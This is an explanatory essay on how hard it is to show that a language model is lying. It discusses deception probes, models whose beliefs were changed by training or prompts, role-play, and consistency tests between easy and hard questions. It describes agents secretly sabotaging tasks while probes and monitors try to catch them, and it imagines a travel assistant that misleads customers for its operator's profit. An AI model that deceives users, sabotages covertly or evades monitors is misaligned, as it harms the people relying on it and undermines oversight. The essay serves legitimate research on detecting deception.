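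The standard probe scored just 0.37 on a set where roles pressure the model to deny known facts. In one case the model plays a Boeing spokesperson and answers a question about the 737 MAX truthfully, but the probe flags the answer as deceptive. A probe based on instructions to tell outright lies does not flag it. Natarajan and colleagues hypothesise that the probes align with separate dimensions of honesty and correctness. The standard probe may react to the spokesperson breaking with the role, while the other may react more to whether the statement is true.

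They didn't test this hypothesis directly, but it matters for "Sydney". A probe that mainly tracks correctness can flag a wrong answer that involves no dishonesty, while one that mainly tracks whether an answer fits the role may miss a lie that the role calls for. Calling either one a "deception probe" obscures which of these it tracks.

### When the belief itself has changed

A lie detector can't detect a falsehood that the speaker sincerely believes. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, reports a similar problem in two small language models. Probes caught models whose harmful behaviour conflicted with what they represented as acceptable, but mostly missed models that behaved almost identically after training had presented the behaviour as justified.

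This is what we would expect from the false-belief row of the table. If a model has come to believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, its answer doesn't contradict anything inside the model. A lie detector that doesn't flag the answer is working correctly, but the user still gets a wrong answer. A correctness probe could still help if the hidden state resembles those of other errors, though such probes are least reliable on the errors that most resemble recall.

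The finding concerns harmful behaviour rather than facts, and the evidence that the second group's beliefs had changed is indirect. The probes may also have found no signal because the new behaviour no longer resembled what they measure. Either way, a lie detector's failure to detect lying doesn't show that a model's answers are true or its behaviour safe.

### Reflexes, roles and beliefs that depend on the prompt

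Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the main obstacle to testing such detectors is the shortage of examples that anyone can confidently label. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to make someone believe something false to achieve an outcome. This category is narrower than lying and excludes much of what researchers use to test detectors.

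A stick insect misleads predators without intending to. A dog that whines at the door to get into the garden may only have learned that whining works. One test is whether it changes tactics when its owner is clearly sceptical. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may also have learned a reflex, without aiming to make Alice believe anything. Its false answers would be equally consistent either way, so repeating the question can't show whether it is trying to deceive her.

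Role-play also makes lies harder to identify, because a model that says something false in character may not be lying, just as an actor on stage isn't lying to the audience. One benchmark casts the model as a secret service agent who must reassure the President about a possible security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded with stage directions about posture and voice, which suggests that it was writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked it who had probably written prompts like these, it often guessed AI safety researchers.

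A prompt can also change what a model believes. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, Gemini was very hard to convince otherwise. Smith and colleagues think this is better described as a changed belief than as a lie about identity. Prompts from the secret-agent benchmark had a weaker effect, and Gemini almost always gave its real identity once the researchers told it to stop role-playing.

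A researcher using the neutral-prompt method can mistake role-play or a changed belief for a lie. If a model answers "Canberra" under a neutral prompt and "Sydney" under another, the second prompt may have given it a reason to lie, a character to play or a new belief. Asking the model in the second context whether it is lying doesn't help, because a lying model would repeat the lie. The researcher has to infer the belief from some other context, where it may be different.

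Observers can often work out what an animal believes from what it does, because they have a fair idea of what it wants. Nobody has an equally good account of what language models want, if they want anything. A model's statements in a chat are also its only actions, so observers have no separate behaviour to compare them with. Smith and colleagues suggest that agents may offer better evidence, since an agent can say one thing and do another.

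They also discuss detecting known falsehoods, an approach Hollinsworth and colleagues later adopted. It doesn't require showing intent, but it still requires showing what the model believes when it produces the statement.

### Inconsistency between easy and hard questions

Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, object to treating answers to neutral prompts as honest, because a model might deceive without being prompted to. They look for deception in contradictions between a model's answers to a hard question and an easier one about the same fact.

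In one test for deception, researchers give a model a list, in random order, of which people can contact which others, and ask whether a message could pass from the first person in a chain to the last. In the broken chains one link is missing, so the right answer is no. After the model answers, the researchers ask about a shorter stretch of the same chain that contains the gap. They treat the answer to the shorter question as the model's belief and the answer to the longer one as its expression of that belief. The deceptive behaviour score is the probability that the model gets the longer question wrong and the shorter one right.

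Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this score can't distinguish deception from guessing on hard questions due to a lack of ability. They add a deceptive intention score, the log ratio of accuracy on intact chains to accuracy on broken ones, which is far from zero if the model favours one kind of conclusion. Logically reversed questions cancel out any simple preference for the word "yes" or "no". Across 16 models, the sizes of the two scores had a rank correlation above 0.69, and in most models both rose as the chains got longer. Wu and colleagues take high values on both as strong evidence of deception.

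Lack of ability could produce that pattern too. Suppose a model loses track of a chain of 40 names and tends to assume that the path is complete. It is right on 95% of the intact chains, 40% of the broken ones, and 95% of the short questions. If its errors on the long and short questions are independent, the behaviour score is 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57, and the intention score is ln(0.95/0.40) ≈ 0.87. Both scores are high and would fall on shorter chains, even though the model has no concealed belief and no goal beyond answering the question. It may get the short question right simply because that question is easier.

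The definition also leaves out the case at issue here, a consistently wrong answer, which Wu and colleagues treat as a hallucination. A model that says "Sydney" to every version of the question, easy or hard, isn't deceptive by their measure, even though repeating a wrong answer tends to make people suspect deception.

### What probes can contribute

Probes can still help catch deception even though it is difficult to prove what a model believes. On the seven hidden behaviours that both evaluations cover, Hollinsworth and colleagues report a median AUROC of 0.94 for the axial probe with the reasoning left in, compared with 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe, though the evaluations differ in their questions and some other details. Single-layer linear probes trained on the new dataset had medians between 0.74 and 0.86, so part of the gain probably comes from reading more of the hidden states. Conclusions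 based on one weak probe can therefore go out of date quickly.

Probes also did well on agents that carried out a secret task alongside an ordinary one. In 14 such scenarios, the best probe on a large Qwen model had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions. At a false positive rate of 1% on harmless steps, the best probe caught at least 25 percentage points more of the steps after the sabotage began than a monitor based on Kimi K3. The agents had explicit instructions to carry out the secret task. Their hidden states could reflect those instructions, which the monitors had no access to. An agent that developed such a plan without instructions might be harder to catch.

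Cooney and colleagues separate two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector can serve as one tool among several, in which case it only has to pick up something that goes along with misbehaviour. The strong hope is that it can support claims such as a 95% probability that a model doesn't hold a certain goal. The evidence for the weak hope is now fairly good. A reading that prompts someone to investigate an agent's actions, or to look up the capital of Australia, is useful whether or not the model lied. Fulfilling the strong hope would require a detector that works on models whose beliefs nobody can check in another way, and no study here tests whether a detector does.

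### What would justify calling the answer a lie

A travel assistant might tell every customer that the capital of Australia is Sydney, perhaps because its operator earns more from hotels there. If it gave the same answer ten times while a probe of its internal state indicated uncertainty, that would be a reason to investigate. Calling the answer a lie would require evidence that the model believes Sydney is not the capital, that it holds this belief while answering, and that the answer serves to mislead.

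The model should say "Canberra" when the commercial incentive is absent, across different wordings and without an answer key to copy. It should also use the fact in tasks that don't ask for it, for instance by addressing a letter for the federal parliament to Canberra. Using a belief in unfamiliar tasks is better evidence than stating it, because a memorised reply is less likely to carry over to them. Comparison with the base model can help to rule out a guess that further training made consistent.

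The belief also has to be present in the conversation where the model says "Sydney". The best evidence would be an action there that depends on the truth, such as booking a flight to Canberra for a customer who has asked to visit the capital, while telling them the capital is Sydney. A probe could add support if it rated "Canberra" as right and "Sydney" as wrong in the same conversation. Researchers would first have to show, on separate data, that the probe doesn't give the same readings when the model is sincerely wrong, has stuck to a guess or is disobeying a prompt.

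To rule out a conditioned response, a tester can vary whether the operator gains from the false answer and what the customer already knows. A model that is trying to mislead should have less reason to say "Sydney" when the operator earns nothing from it, and it might change its approach with a customer who has just read that the capital is Canberra. A conditioned response would be less likely to adapt. The customer must also have no reason to take the conversation as fiction, and nothing should suggest to the model that it is acting out a scene.

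The original example has none of this. The model answered "Sydney" to a plain question, nobody has shown that it relies on "Canberra" anywhere else, and the probe's 40% is compatible with either a false belief or a guess that has become a fixed answer. On that evidence, there is no good reason to call "Sydney" a lie rather than a repeated error that the probe rates as doubtful.
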